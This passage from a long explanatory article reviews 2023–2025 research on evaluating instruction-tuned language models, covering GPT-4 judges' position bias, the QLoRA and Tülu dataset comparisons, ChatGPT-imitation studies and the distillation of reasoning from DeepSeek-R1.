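GPT-4 gave higher scores to whichever response came first in its prompt. The 13B model trained on FLAN v2 got 32.4% of ChatGPT's score when ChatGPT's answer came first and 61.2% when its own answer came first. The published 47.0% is the mean of the results from the two orders.

Presenting the answers in only one order could have changed the ranking at the bottom of the table. The Self-Instruct model scores higher than the FLAN v2 model when ChatGPT's answers come first (38.0% to 32.4%), but FLAN v2 scores slightly higher when they come second (61.2% to 60.5%).

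LMSYS had already instructed GPT-4 in its prompt not to let the order of the answers affect its judgement. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) tested how well this worked on the same 80 questions by swapping the two answers and counting how often GPT-4's verdict changed. Between Vicuna-13B and ChatGPT, it changed on 37 questions, and Vicuna's win rate was 51.3% when its answer came first and 23.8% when it came second. Between Vicuna-13B and the weaker Alpaca-13B, the verdict changed on only 4 questions, and Vicuna's win rate was 92.5% in both positions.

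So the order of the answers decides close contests but not lopsided ones. It can still change the scores in a lopsided contest considerably. In the QLoRA figures, order moved the weak FLAN v2 model by 29 points and the strong Guanaco-65B by only 5. If GPT-4 gave a weak model's answer 3 and ChatGPT's 9, and then 5 and 8 after a swap, the weak model's score would rise from 33% to 63% of ChatGPT's, but ChatGPT would still win. Strong answers have less room to move, because a response already worth 9 out of 10 can gain at most one point from going first.

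When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge pairs of near-identical answers, it favored whichever answer came first in 30% of cases and whichever came second in 5%. Not all LLM judges favor the first answer. In the study by Wang, Li and colleagues, ChatGPT rated Vicuna's answers above its own on 2.5% of questions when Vicuna's came first and 82.5% when they came second.

Dettmers and colleagues averaged over both orders, which removes most of this problem from the main comparison. Even in its favorable position, the 13B FLAN v2 model scored 61.2%, far below Guanaco-13B's 87.3% in its unfavorable position.

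### How much the Vicuna score can show

With only 80 questions, the scores have wide margins of error. Guanaco-65B scored 99.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of ±4.4 points, which overlaps with those of Guanaco-33B (97.8%) and Vicuna-13B (94.9%). The paper also attributes the uncertainty to the 10-point scale, since an 8 may mean different things for a poem and an estimate, and recommends direct comparisons with Elo ratings instead. The 51-point gap between the two 65B models is more than ten times the margin, so this uncertainty affects the ranking of good chatbots but has little effect on the result for FLAN v2.

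More broadly, the researchers questioned whether either test measured what people thought it did. In their abstract, they call current chatbot benchmarks "not trustworthy" for judging how good a chatbot is. When they compared answers from ChatGPT and Guanaco-65B themselves, they often disagreed about which was better. They also looked for failures that the scores had missed. Guanaco confidently named the wrong singer for an obscure song. When asked to factorize 1833, it said the number was prime and then gave an incorrect factorization. The paper's own correction shows how easily a careful reader can miss a confidently stated error, because it gives 3 × 17 × 43, which equals 2193, instead of 3 × 13 × 47.

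LMSYS soon replaced the Vicuna prompts with MT-Bench, a harder set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up. In a notice on *vicuna-blog-eval* (2023), an archive of the older test's code and data, LMSYS recommends against using that test because the questions are "relatively easy" and the method doesn't address the order effect. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) lists Guanaco-65B at 6.41 out of 10 on MT-Bench, against 7.94 for ChatGPT's underlying model, with GPT-4 again as the judge. Guanaco-65B thus got 81% of ChatGPT's score, compared with 99.3% on the Vicuna prompts. Visitors to Chatbot Arena also preferred ChatGPT to Guanaco-33B by 65 Elo points, which corresponds to ChatGPT winning about 59% of the time.

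Guanaco therefore came close to ChatGPT partly because the questions were easy. Its lead over Alpaca is better supported, since Guanaco-33B scored 6.53 on MT-Bench and Alpaca-13B only 4.53, although some of that gap comes from the difference in model size. The leaderboard has no LLaMA model trained on FLAN v2 alone, so it can't show whether harder questions would have narrowed the widest gap in the QLoRA study.

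## Twelve datasets compared in the Tülu study

The QLoRA study compared scores on a single benchmark, MMLU, with GPT-4's ratings of responses to 80 easy prompts. A month later, in June 2023, Wang and colleagues made a broader comparison. They trained LLaMA-13B on each of twelve instruction datasets, tested the models on five capability benchmarks, and had GPT-4 compare their responses with those of text-davinci-003 on 805 prompts.

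The model trained on FLAN V2 had the highest MMLU score of the twelve, 50.6, and the lowest win rate, 3.2%. The model trained on ShareGPT scored 49.3 on MMLU and won 70.5% of its comparisons. However, the ShareGPT model had a slightly higher average across the five benchmarks, and both the size and the direction of the disagreement vary by benchmark. This complicates the contrast between the two models, which people often cite as proof that benchmarks and preferences disagree.

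### The datasets and the training

Three of the datasets are templated: Super-NaturalInstructions, a sample of 100,000 examples from FLAN V2, and CoT, a sample of the same size from the FLAN collection's chain-of-thought tasks. People wrote Open Assistant and Dolly from scratch. Dolly has 15,011 examples by employees of the software company Databricks. OpenAI's models generated six more datasets. Three of these, Self-Instruct, Unnatural Instructions and Alpaca, have appeared in earlier comparisons. Code-Alpaca applies Alpaca's method to programming, GPT4-Alpaca keeps Alpaca's instructions but takes the responses from GPT-4, and Baize consists of ChatGPT's conversations with itself. The twelfth dataset, ShareGPT, has prompts from real users.

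Wang and colleagues put every dataset into one chat format, so a one-word label from a templated task became an assistant's complete turn. They updated all of LLaMA's weights, made two passes through each dataset and computed the loss only on responses. This removed some of the differences in settings that had complicated the QLoRA comparison. They did not equalise the number of examples, but size can't explain much of the outcome. The model trained on Baize, the largest dataset with 210,311 examples, won 21.9% of comparisons, while the model trained on Open Assistant, which had a sixth as many examples, won 58.1%.

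The benchmarks also differed in what their prompts included. MMLU prompts had no worked examples, while GSM8K prompts had eight with reasoning and BBH prompts had three. TyDiQA prompts had one example and a passage containing the answer. HumanEval was scored by pass@10, the estimated chance that at least one of ten generated programs passes the tests. To save time, the researchers used only 200 of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, so each question is worth half a percentage point.

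Wang and colleagues also ran MMLU with five worked examples, as the QLoRA study had, so the two sets of scores can be compared. The 13B models trained on FLAN V2 scored 51.2 in the Tülu study and 51.4 in the QLoRA study, and those trained on Self-Instruct scored 32.1 and 33.3. The FLAN V2 results are not fully independent, because Artidoro Pagnoni of the QLoRA team supplied the data. The studies disagreed on Open Assistant, where the Tülu study's model scored 36.7, far below the 46.4 of the QLoRA study's Guanaco-13B. Wang and colleagues used 34,795 examples, almost four times as many as Dettmers and colleagues, and trained the whole model rather than adapters. Either difference might explain the gap. Without worked examples, the Tülu study's model scored 43.3, slightly above untuned LLaMA, so the effect of Open Assistant on MMLU depends heavily on how the model is trained and prompted.

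### AlpacaEval's 805 prompts

The preference side of the study used AlpacaEval, whose prompts come from *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a project that simulated human feedback with language models. Its makers pooled five existing test sets:

| Source of the prompts | Number |
|---|---|
| Self-Instruct's human evaluation | 252 |
| Open Assistant's test set | 188 |
| Test set for Koala, a Berkeley chatbot | 156 |
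| Anthropic's helpfulness test set | 129 |
| Vicuna test | 80 |

Almost a quarter of the prompts come from Open Assistant, which also produced one of the training sets, and this overlap might have raised the win rate of the model trained on that set. But sharing a source with the test prompts evidently isn't enough to win, because Self-Instruct contributed even more of the prompts and the model trained on its generated data won only 5.0% of the time.

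For each prompt, GPT-4 ranks two responses presented in random order. According to the *AlpacaEval* documentation, identical responses count as half a win. Each pair appears in only one order, but GPT-4's bias toward one position should mostly cancel out over 805 prompts. The standard error of a win rate can't exceed 1.8 points with this many prompts, so the gap between 3.2% and 70.5% isn't sampling noise.

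Tatsu Lab, which made AlpacaEval, also compared GPT-4 with crowdworkers on about 650 instructions, each judged by four people. GPT-4 picked the majority's choice 69.2% of the time, while a single crowdworker picked the choice of the other three 65.7% of the time. GPT-4 therefore did well as a substitute for one more crowdworker, although Tatsu Lab cautions in its public ranking, the *AlpacaEval Leaderboard*, that the instructions are mostly simple.

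A model can have a low win rate on AlpacaEval even when most of its responses are acceptable. OpenAI's text-davinci-001 beat text-davinci-003 only 15.2% of the time, yet human evaluators in Self-Instruct rated 69% of text-davinci-001's responses acceptable. But 3.2% is much lower, at about 26 wins in 805 comparisons.

### The scores

Response length in the table is the mean number of tokens per response in the training data, and the mean score is the unweighted average of the five benchmark scores. Wang and colleagues didn't run AlpacaEval on untuned LLaMA because it follows instructions poorly without further prompting, so the study can't show whether training on FLAN V2 made LLaMA's answers to AlpacaEval prompts better or worse.

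| Training data | Response length | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | TyDiQA | HumanEval | Mean | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (LLaMA-13B) | – | 42.3 | 14.5 | 39.3 | 43.2 | 28.6 | 33.6 | – |
| ShareGPT | 358 | 49.3 | 27.0 | 40.4 | 30.5 | 34.1 | 36.3 | 70.5% |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 162 | 46.9 | 16.5 | 38.8 | 23.5 | 36.6 | 32.5 | 63.1% |
| Open Assistant | 213 | 43.3 | 15.0 | 39.6 | 33.4 | 31.9 | 32.6 | 58.1% |
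| Alpaca | 65 | 45.0 | 9.5 | 36.6 | 31.1 | 29.9 | 30.4 | 21.9% |
| Baize | 53 | 43.7 | 10.0 | 38.7 | 33.6 | 28.7 | 30.9 | 21.9% |
| Code-Alpaca | 68 | 42.5 | 13.5 | 35.6 | 38.9 | 34.2 | 32.9 | 15.8% |
| Dolly | 91 | 45.6 | 18.0 | 28.4 | 46.5 | 31.0 | 33.9 | 13.7% |
| Unnatural Instructions | 24 | 46.4 | 8.0 | 33.7 | 40.9 | 23.9 | 30.6 | 8.4% |
| CoT | 53 | 44.2 | 40.0 | 41.9 | 47.8 | 23.7 | 39.5 | 6.0% |
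| Self-Instruct | 29 | 30.4 | 11.0 | 30.7 | 41.3 | 12.5 | 25.2 | 5.0% |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 39 | 49.7 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 50.2 | 12.9 | 24.3 | 4.2% |
| FLAN V2 | 31 | 50.6 | 20.0 | 40.8 | 47.2 | 16.8 | 35.1 | 3.2% |

Three models won more than 58% of their comparisons, and the other nine won less than 22%. Those three were trained on the datasets with the longest responses. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between a model's win rate and the average number of different tokens in its responses.

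All three templated datasets rank near the bottom, with win rates of 6% or less. Self-Instruct and Unnatural Instructions contain no converted academic datasets, but their responses are just as short and their models did about as badly, so the study doesn't isolate templates as the cause of a low win rate. A conversational format doesn't guarantee a high win rate either. The model trained on Baize reached only 21.9%, and Anthropic's HH-RLHF conversations had also given disappointing results in the QLoRA study.

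The ShareGPT result has some outside support. Vicuna-13B, which LMSYS trained on ShareGPT data, has a win rate of 70.4% on the AlpacaEval leaderboard. On AlpacaFarm's version of the test, which uses shorter reference responses, the ShareGPT model also scored higher than the FLAN V2 model, 68.9% to 5.5%.

Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca are the best-controlled pair in the table because both contain the same 52,002 instructions. Replacing text-davinci-003's responses with GPT-4's nearly tripled the win rate, from 21.9% to 63.1%, and raised the benchmark mean by 2 points. The responses must account for the change, but it is harder to say what about them made the difference. GPT-4 is the stronger model, its responses were two and a half times as long, and it was also the judge. The *AlpacaEval* documentation warns that a judge may favor models trained on its own output.

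### ShareGPT and FLAN V2 without the win rate

Wang and colleagues published an average for each model that counts the AlpacaEval win rate as a sixth test. On that average, ShareGPT leads FLAN V2 by 42.0 to 29.8. More than 11 points of that 12.2-point lead come from the win rate, so the published average can't show whether benchmarks and preferences agree.

On the five benchmarks alone, ShareGPT's mean is 36.3 and FLAN V2's is 35.1. Despite these similar averages, the ShareGPT model scores 17.3 points higher on HumanEval and 7 points higher on GSM8K, but 16.7 points lower on TyDiQA. On MMLU and BBH, the two models are within 1.3 points of each other.

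ShareGPT and FLAN V2 are effectively tied on the benchmark average, although their win rates differ by 67 points. ShareGPT's average is higher only because of its seven-point lead on GSM8K, which amounts to 14 questions out of 200 and has a standard error of about 4 points. Without GSM8K, FLAN V2 leads by 38.9 to 38.6.

Open Assistant and GPT4-Alpaca fit the usual pattern better. The models trained on them rank second and third in win rate among the twelve, but their benchmark means of 32.6 and 32.5 are below untuned LLaMA's 33.6. TyDiQA accounts for both deficits. Without it, both models score higher than untuned LLaMA, averaging 32.5 and 34.7 against its 31.2.

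The templated datasets raised some benchmark scores and lowered others. Wang and colleagues write that these datasets brought "large improvements" in the capabilities tested, which is true of particular pairings, such as CoT with GSM8K, where the score rose from 14.5 to 40.0. But all three templated datasets lowered the HumanEval score. Super-NaturalInstructions had the worst benchmark mean of the twelve datasets because its GSM8K and BBH scores fell to 4.0 and 4.5 when the model had to write out its reasoning. CoT had the best mean, 39.5, and most of its advantage over untuned LLaMA came from GSM8K, whose prompts ask for the kind of written reasoning that CoT contains.

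### Five benchmarks, five different correlations

To calculate a rank correlation, rank the twelve models by benchmark score and again by win rate, and let $d_i$ be the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. Spearman's formula is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of models. For $n = 12$ the denominator is 1,716. The FLAN V2 model is first on MMLU and twelfth in win rate, so its difference is 11 and it adds 121 to the sum. ShareGPT, third on MMLU and first in win rate, adds 4. Alpaca and Baize have the same win rate and share rank 4.5. The squared differences for MMLU add up to 325.5, which gives $\rho = 1 - 1953/1716$, or about −0.14.

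The same calculation for the other benchmarks gives very different answers. The right-hand column repeats it for the nine datasets that are not templated.

| Benchmark | Correlation with win rate, all 12 | Without the 3 templated datasets |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| BBH | 0.27 | 0.93 |
| GSM8K | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| MMLU | −0.14 | 0.53 |
| TyDiQA | −0.91 | −0.90 |
| Mean of the five | 0.18 | 0.50 |

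With twelve models, a correlation must be at least about 0.59 in either direction to be unlikely to arise by chance. Only HumanEval and TyDiQA meet that threshold. A researcher who tested the models only on HumanEval would have concluded that benchmarks and GPT-4 agree well. Testing only on TyDiQA would have suggested that they are almost perfectly opposed, and testing only on MMLU that they are unrelated.

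Leaving out the templated datasets raises the correlation with the win rate for MMLU, GSM8K and BBH, with the largest increase for BBH. In this respect the Tülu results match those of the QLoRA study. The correlation for TyDiQA hardly changes, so the difference between templated and other data doesn't explain why it conflicts with the win rate. Even among the other nine datasets, those with the highest win rates under GPT-4's judgment tended to lower TyDiQA scores the most.

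Wang and colleagues suggest that the models lost some of their multilingual ability because most of the datasets contain little or no text in languages other than English. This doesn't easily explain the result for Open Assistant, which includes conversations in 35 languages but still lowered LLaMA's score by almost 10 points. Another possible reason is that F1 penalizes extra words, so a model that has learned to answer in full paragraphs may lose points even if its Finnish or Swahili is no worse.

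HumanEval, by contrast, rewards programs that run, and training data made up mostly of short answers contain few examples as long as a function. Wang and colleagues attribute success on such specialised tests to training data that represent the task well, which is consistent with Code-Alpaca's score of 34.2. Code-Alpaca also weakens the correlation with win rate more than any other dataset, because its model ranked second at coding but only sixth in win rate.

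The study also included two tests that the researchers classed as safety tests and kept separate from the five capability benchmarks. Both are automatic, like MMLU, but classifiers score the responses. TruthfulQA asks questions that invite common misconceptions, and its classifiers judge whether each answer is both true and informative. The ShareGPT model scored 60.0 and the FLAN V2 model 33.4, and the rank correlation with win rate across the twelve datasets is 0.80. ToxiGen uses prompts designed to draw out hateful text. The ShareGPT model gave toxic responses 2.5% of the time, compared with 61.4% for the FLAN V2 model. With models ranked from least to most toxic, the correlation with win rate is 0.67. If the researchers had counted these tests among the capability benchmarks, the average would have favored chat data considerably more.

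How much benchmarks and preferences disagree in this study therefore depends on the benchmark. The disagreement is clear for MMLU, TyDiQA and the FLAN V2 model, but it nearly disappears for coding and truthfulness. A five-test average hides these opposite results.

### The two mixtures

Since no dataset was best at everything, Wang and colleagues combined several. Their human mixture contains about 250,000 examples from FLAN V2, CoT, Dolly and Open Assistant. The name refers to who wrote the data, but it can mislead because 80% of the examples come from FLAN V2 and CoT, which are templated. A larger mixture adds GPT4-Alpaca, Code-Alpaca and ShareGPT, for a total of about 491,000 examples, 41% of them templated. Tülu is LLaMA trained on this larger mixture. Both mixtures leave out Super-NaturalInstructions because FLAN V2 already covers most of its tasks.

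| Training data, 13B | Mean of five benchmarks | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN V2 | 35.1 | 3.2% |
| Open Assistant | 32.6 | 58.1% |
| Human mixture | 40.1 | 35.0% |
| ShareGPT | 36.3 | 70.5% |
| Larger mixture (Tülu) | 42.9 | 56.5% |

Both mixtures beat all the individual datasets on the benchmark mean but had lower win rates than some of them. Tülu's benchmark mean was 6.7 points higher than that of ShareGPT alone, but its win rate was 14 points lower. The human mixture's benchmark mean was 7.4 points higher than that of Open Assistant alone, but its win rate was 23 points lower.

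Tülu's gain over ShareGPT came mostly from two tests. The two models scored the same on MMLU, but Tülu scored 13.5 points higher on GSM8K, which tests grade-school maths, and 15.1 points higher on TyDiQA, where models give short answers from a passage. A user who needed neither skill would have had little reason to accept Tülu's lower win rate.

This drawback may be avoidable. The researchers combined the datasets without adjusting their proportions, which they left for later work, so the results cover only one mixture, and it contains many short academic answers. Even with those answers included, GPT-4 preferred Tülu-13B to text-davinci-003 more than half the time.

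### The human study

The paper's human evaluation used 332 prompts from AlpacaEval, of which 252 came from Self-Instruct and 80 from the Vicuna test. Wang and colleagues recruited 18 raters, all researchers at the Allen Institute for AI or students at the University of Washington, the two institutions behind Tülu. For each prompt, a rater saw two responses in random order with the models' names hidden. The rater judged whether each was acceptable, then compared the two for helpfulness. Raters could use Google and other tools, which GPT-4 could not do as a judge.

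To measure agreement, the researchers gave 119 of the examples to two raters each. Pairs of raters agreed on acceptability 84% of the time. For the comparisons, the researchers ignored the difference between "clearly" and "slightly", and gave one point when both raters reached the same verdict and half a point when only one called a tie. Agreement by this measure was 0.72. The researchers saw this much noise as a reason for caution about earlier human evaluations that used few examples.

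The study compared Tülu-65B, the version built on the largest LLaMA, separately with ChatGPT, Tülu-7B, and LLaMA-65B trained on the human mixture. None of the four models was trained only on templated data or only on chat data. The 65B human-mixture model comes closest to being trained on templated data, but its mixture included Open Assistant, and the model trained on that dataset had done well in GPT-4's comparisons.

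The original paper shows the results as charts. *Scalable Data Paradigms for Steering General-Purpose Language Models* (Wang, 2025), the first author's doctoral thesis, gives the percentages. The table lists the acceptability ratings alongside the automatic results for the same models.

| Model | Mean of five benchmarks | Win rate (GPT-4) | Acceptable (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70.1 | 83.6% | 90.1% |
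| Tülu-65B | 55.7 | 61.8% | 79.8% |
| Human mixture, 65B | 55.6 | 43.4% | 72.3% |
| Tülu-7B | 36.2 | 48.6% | 68.7% |

The models' acceptability ratings span 21 points, while their GPT-4 win rates span 40. The two rankings differ only in that GPT-4 placed Tülu-7B above the 65B human-mixture model. People found most responses from each of the four models acceptable, including the model whose training data were 80% templated.

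In the direct comparisons, raters chose as follows:

| Tülu-65B against | Tülu-65B better | Tie | Other model better |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 27.7% | 33.1% | 39.2% |
| Tülu-7B | 45.2% | 31.9% | 22.8% |
| Human mixture, 65B | 50.0% | 29.8% | 20.1% |

Around three in ten verdicts were ties. Tülu-65B was clearly better than ChatGPT on 7.2% of prompts and clearly worse on 19.9%. It was clearly better than the human-mixture model on 26.8% and clearly worse on 7.8%.

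### Equal benchmark scores, unequal preferences

The paper makes two claims about these results that are hard to reconcile. According to its abstract, preference evaluations by models and people "fail to reflect differences in model capabilities" that the benchmarks reveal. But in discussing the human study, it reports that the human results "largely correlate" with both the benchmarks and GPT-4's win rates.

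The evidence for the second statement is that every method ranked ChatGPT above Tülu-65B, and Tülu-65B above Tülu-7B. These comparisons are easy because ChatGPT's benchmark mean was 14 points above Tülu-65B's, which was almost 20 points above Tülu-7B's. Two evaluation methods could agree on such comparisons and still disagree about a great deal.

The comparison between Tülu-65B and the human-mixture model is the most informative because the two share a base model and differ only in training data. Their benchmark means were nearly equal, at 55.7 and 55.6. The human-mixture model was ahead by 0.4 to 1.7 points on four of the five tests, and Tülu-65B was ahead by 4.8 points on HumanEval. Yet raters preferred Tülu-65B by 50.0% to 20.1%, a margin of 30 points. Its margin over Tülu-7B, which had far lower benchmark scores, was 22 points. With 332 prompts, each margin has a standard error of about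 4 points, so the two may not truly differ. Judging by the benchmark means, however, Tülu-65B should have roughly tied with the human-mixture model and beaten Tülu-7B easily.

This is evidence of a mismatch between benchmarks and human preferences, and like the QLoRA and Self-Instruct mismatches, it appears in a comparison between two sets of training data. The abstract describes a different mismatch, in which preference ratings don't reflect differences in capability. Here people strongly preferred one model over another with a similar benchmark average. None of the study's three pairs had a clear benchmark gap without a matching preference, so the study doesn't support the abstract's wording for human raters.

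Such pairs are easy to find in the 13B results when GPT-4 is the judge. The CoT model's benchmark mean was 7 points higher than the Open Assistant model's, but its win rate was 52 points lower. The paper's introduction limits its claim to evaluation by a model, and the results support that claim.

The two statements are compatible if each applies to a different kind of comparison. Benchmarks and preferences agreed when one model was much larger or stronger than the other, but they could disagree when the models shared a base and differed in their training data. The human study doesn't show whether people would have rated the FLAN V2 model as harshly as GPT-4 did. Wang and colleagues could have tested this with two 13B models they had already trained, one on FLAN V2 and one on ShareGPT, but they didn't show either model's responses to the raters.

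## Models trained to imitate ChatGPT

LLaMA's highest win rate in the Tülu study came from training on ShareGPT, where most of the responses are ChatGPT's. This could mean that LLaMA had acquired some of ChatGPT's ability, or only that it had learned to write like ChatGPT. A few weeks earlier, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) had tried to distinguish between these explanations in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the answers from their best imitation model as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But the same kind of training lowered LLaMA-13B's score on Natural Questions, a test of factual recall, from 20 to 15.

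The researchers concluded that training a model to imitate another transfers style but little knowledge or skill. Since 2025, models trained on long written reasoning from stronger models have improved greatly at mathematics and programming, so the conclusion no longer holds for every skill. It has held up better for factual knowledge.

### Broad and narrow imitation

The researchers worked at UC Berkeley, where several of them had released their own imitation model, Koala, in April 2023. They wanted to check claims that such models nearly matched ChatGPT, such as LMSYS's claim that Vicuna reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality.

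The dataset for broad imitation, ShareGPT-Mix, combined about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a public research corpus, and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on two Discord servers. Its requests varied widely. The average BLEU overlap between a request and the most similar other request was 8%, compared with 61% in Super-NaturalInstructions.

To build a dataset for narrow imitation, the researchers took ten questions and answers from Natural Questions, such as "who plays the medical examiner on hawaii five-o?" (Masi Oka). They showed ChatGPT five of these at a time and asked it to write similar ones with answers of a few words. They called the resulting 6,000 examples NQ-Synthetic.

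"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" describes training GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 billion and 13 billion) on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT output. LLaMA-13B had already trained on a trillion tokens, about 6,700 times the largest of those amounts.

### The crowd workers' ratings

The human evaluation used 255 prompts, none of them close to a training example. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 71 workers compared pairs of answers, one from an imitation model and one from ChatGPT. Each pair appeared in random order without the models' names, and workers chose the better answer or rated the two equal. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority vote determined the result.

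The 70% figure includes ties, so it doesn't show parity with ChatGPT. A model that won 20% of the comparisons, tied 50% and lost 30% would also score 70%. By the same measure, Tülu-65B scored about 61% against ChatGPT in the Tülu study, although it was five times the size of the largest Berkeley model. The Tülu raters may have been stricter, but the prompts also differed.

Adding more imitation data soon stopped improving the human ratings, but using a larger base model kept improving them. GPT-4's ratings of responses to the same prompts showed the same two trends, though GPT-4 preferred ChatGPT slightly more than the human raters did.

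The researchers left coding and non-English prompts out of this test because they thought crowd workers couldn't review them reliably. In a sample of 50 ShareGPT requests that they sorted by hand, 16% were coding prompts and 14% were non-English. The workers therefore never judged the imitation models' code, although one of the benchmarks tested programming.

### The benchmark scores

On MMLU, Natural Questions and HumanEval, training on ShareGPT-Mix either left scores about where they were or lowered them, and adding more of it didn't help. A larger base model raised all three. The results for Natural Questions also include the models trained on NQ-Synthetic:

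| Training data | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| ShareGPT-Mix | 10 | 15 |
| NQ-Synthetic | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31, 11 points above LLaMA-13B. Training on the 6,000 narrow examples closed 7 points of that gap, while training on the much larger broad dataset widened it by 5.

Gudibande and colleagues take this as evidence that a model can copy one of ChatGPT's behaviors far more easily than its full range of abilities. But LLaMA probably learned to answer briefly from what it already knew, since it is unlikely to have learned many of the tested facts from 6,000 short answers. The drop after broad imitation may also reflect the form of LLaMA's answers more than its knowledge, since exact match can penalize long answers. If so, neither result is strong evidence of how much knowledge LLaMA gained from ChatGPT.

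### The case for style without knowledge

To measure style, the researchers compared each model's answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same prompts. They also compared ChatGPT's answers with a second set of its own to estimate how close a perfect imitator would come.

| Measure | LLaMA | After 20M tokens | After 150M tokens | ChatGPT's second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
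| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Word overlap with ChatGPT's answer | 19.5 | 40.4 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

Most of the change came with the first 20 million tokens. This fits the ratings, which also levelled off early.

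One pair of answers in the paper shows how an imitation model can copy ChatGPT's style without its accuracy. The question was how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method. After each attempt, REINFORCE makes the actions that led to a high total reward more likely. Actor-critic methods add a critic, which makes learning steadier by estimating how much reward to expect. ChatGPT wrote an overview, a list and a summary, and was mostly right. The imitation model's answer had the same three parts but was wrong throughout. For instance, it described REINFORCE as using a separate critic for each action, but REINFORCE has no critic.

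Gudibande and colleagues explain the pattern with a view they credit to John Schulman, then at OpenAI, that pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's knowledge and light fine-tuning only teaches the model to draw on it. Imitation could then do harm. If ChatGPT has learned who sang an obscure song and LLaMA hasn't, training LLaMA to reproduce ChatGPT's answer rewards it for naming a singer without any basis, and it may learn to guess confidently about other songs too.

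The researchers did see value in copying style. Models trained on more imitation data wrote less toxic text because they learned to decline some requests, as ChatGPT does.

### Whether the raters missed errors

The style measures are good evidence that the imitation models came to write like ChatGPT, but weaker evidence about the raters. Gudibande and colleagues didn't report how many of the 255 rated answers were factually wrong, and they didn't test how workers responded to the same content in a different style. Their claim that workers overlooked mistakes is based on the contrast between the ratings and the benchmarks, and on examples such as the actor-critic answer.

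The contrast may also have arisen because many of the test prompts needed little factual recall. In the hand-sorted sample of ShareGPT requests, 31% asked for a piece of writing and 8% for ideas, while 16% were general questions, and the test prompts may have had a similar mix. A model that can't name a television actor may still draft a good email, and a worker could be right to rate that email as highly as ChatGPT's.

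The Tülu study offers a partial check because its raters could look things up. They found a real gap between ChatGPT and Tülu-7B, but also judged most of Tülu-7B's answers acceptable. Both explanations are probably partly true.

### The reply from the Tülu study

Wang and colleagues agreed that no existing dataset brought open models close to the best proprietary ones. But they concluded from the large differences between datasets that imitation data can improve a model considerably if it covers a wide range of skills.

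Their scores partly support them. Training on ShareGPT raised LLaMA-13B's scores on four of the five capability benchmarks, including MMLU, where the Berkeley group had found no gain from similar data. It also raised LLaMA-65B's scores from 50.0 to 59.0 on GSM8K and from 46.9 to 56.2 on HumanEval, but lowered its TyDiQA score from 56.8 to 31.6.

Training on ShareGPT closed only a fifth of the gap between the 13B model and ChatGPT on GSM8K, and less than a tenth on HumanEval. Even without instruction tuning, LLaMA-65B scored 23 points higher than the ShareGPT-trained 13B model on GSM8K and 13 points higher on HumanEval. The Tülu results contradict the finding that broad imitation brings no benchmark gains, but they support the Berkeley group's advice to look for better base models first.

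Variety of skills doesn't explain why the two studies disagree, because ShareGPT-Mix was varied too, and more than half of it came from the same website.

### Reasoning from stronger models

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes a long chain of thought before answering and often checks its work or starts again. R1 learned to do this largely through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company then used fine-tuning alone, without reinforcement learning, to train six smaller open models on about 800,000 examples generated with R1. Researchers call this distillation. The 2023 study used the same method on a different kind of text.

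The results were very different. In the table, AIME is a mathematics contest for strong US high-school students, GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science, and LiveCodeBench tests programming. Qwen is a family of open models from Alibaba. All scores are percentages.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
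| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama 8B, distilled | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning instead | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

R1 scored 79.8 on AIME, so the distilled 32B model came within about 7 points of its teacher. It also did far better than the same base model after DeepSeek's large run of reinforcement learning. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports a similar advantage with only a small number of distilled examples.

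The smallest model beat GPT-4o by almost 20 points on contest mathematics but trailed it by 16 points on both science and programming.

DeepSeek's data differed from ShareGPT-Mix in several ways. It averaged 5,355 tokens per example and totaled 4.3 billion tokens, about 29 times the largest amount in the 2023 study. Three-quarters of the examples were mathematics or code, and for reasoning problems DeepSeek kept only the responses it judged correct. The base models were also much stronger than the original LLaMA.

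Later experiments make the amount of data look less important. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), Li, Cao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 examples from R1. If those examples were as long as DeepSeek's, they held about 91 million tokens, fewer than the Berkeley group's largest dataset. The model's LiveCodeBench score rose from 48.9 to 57.0, and its AIME 2024 score rose from 16.7 to 56.7. AIME has only 30 questions, so small differences mean little, but this gain amounts to 12 more correct answers.

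The written-out working mattered a great deal. Li and colleagues also trained the 32B model on short worked solutions from a public collection of mathematics problems, and its AIME score fell to 13.3. Training it instead on about 4,600 long traces (full records of a model's reasoning) from QwQ-32B-Preview, another reasoning model, raised the score to 40.0. Microsoft had already trained Orca on explanations from GPT-4, a stronger model, in 2023, but the QwQ traces also included false starts and corrections.

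### Which parts of a trace a model learns from

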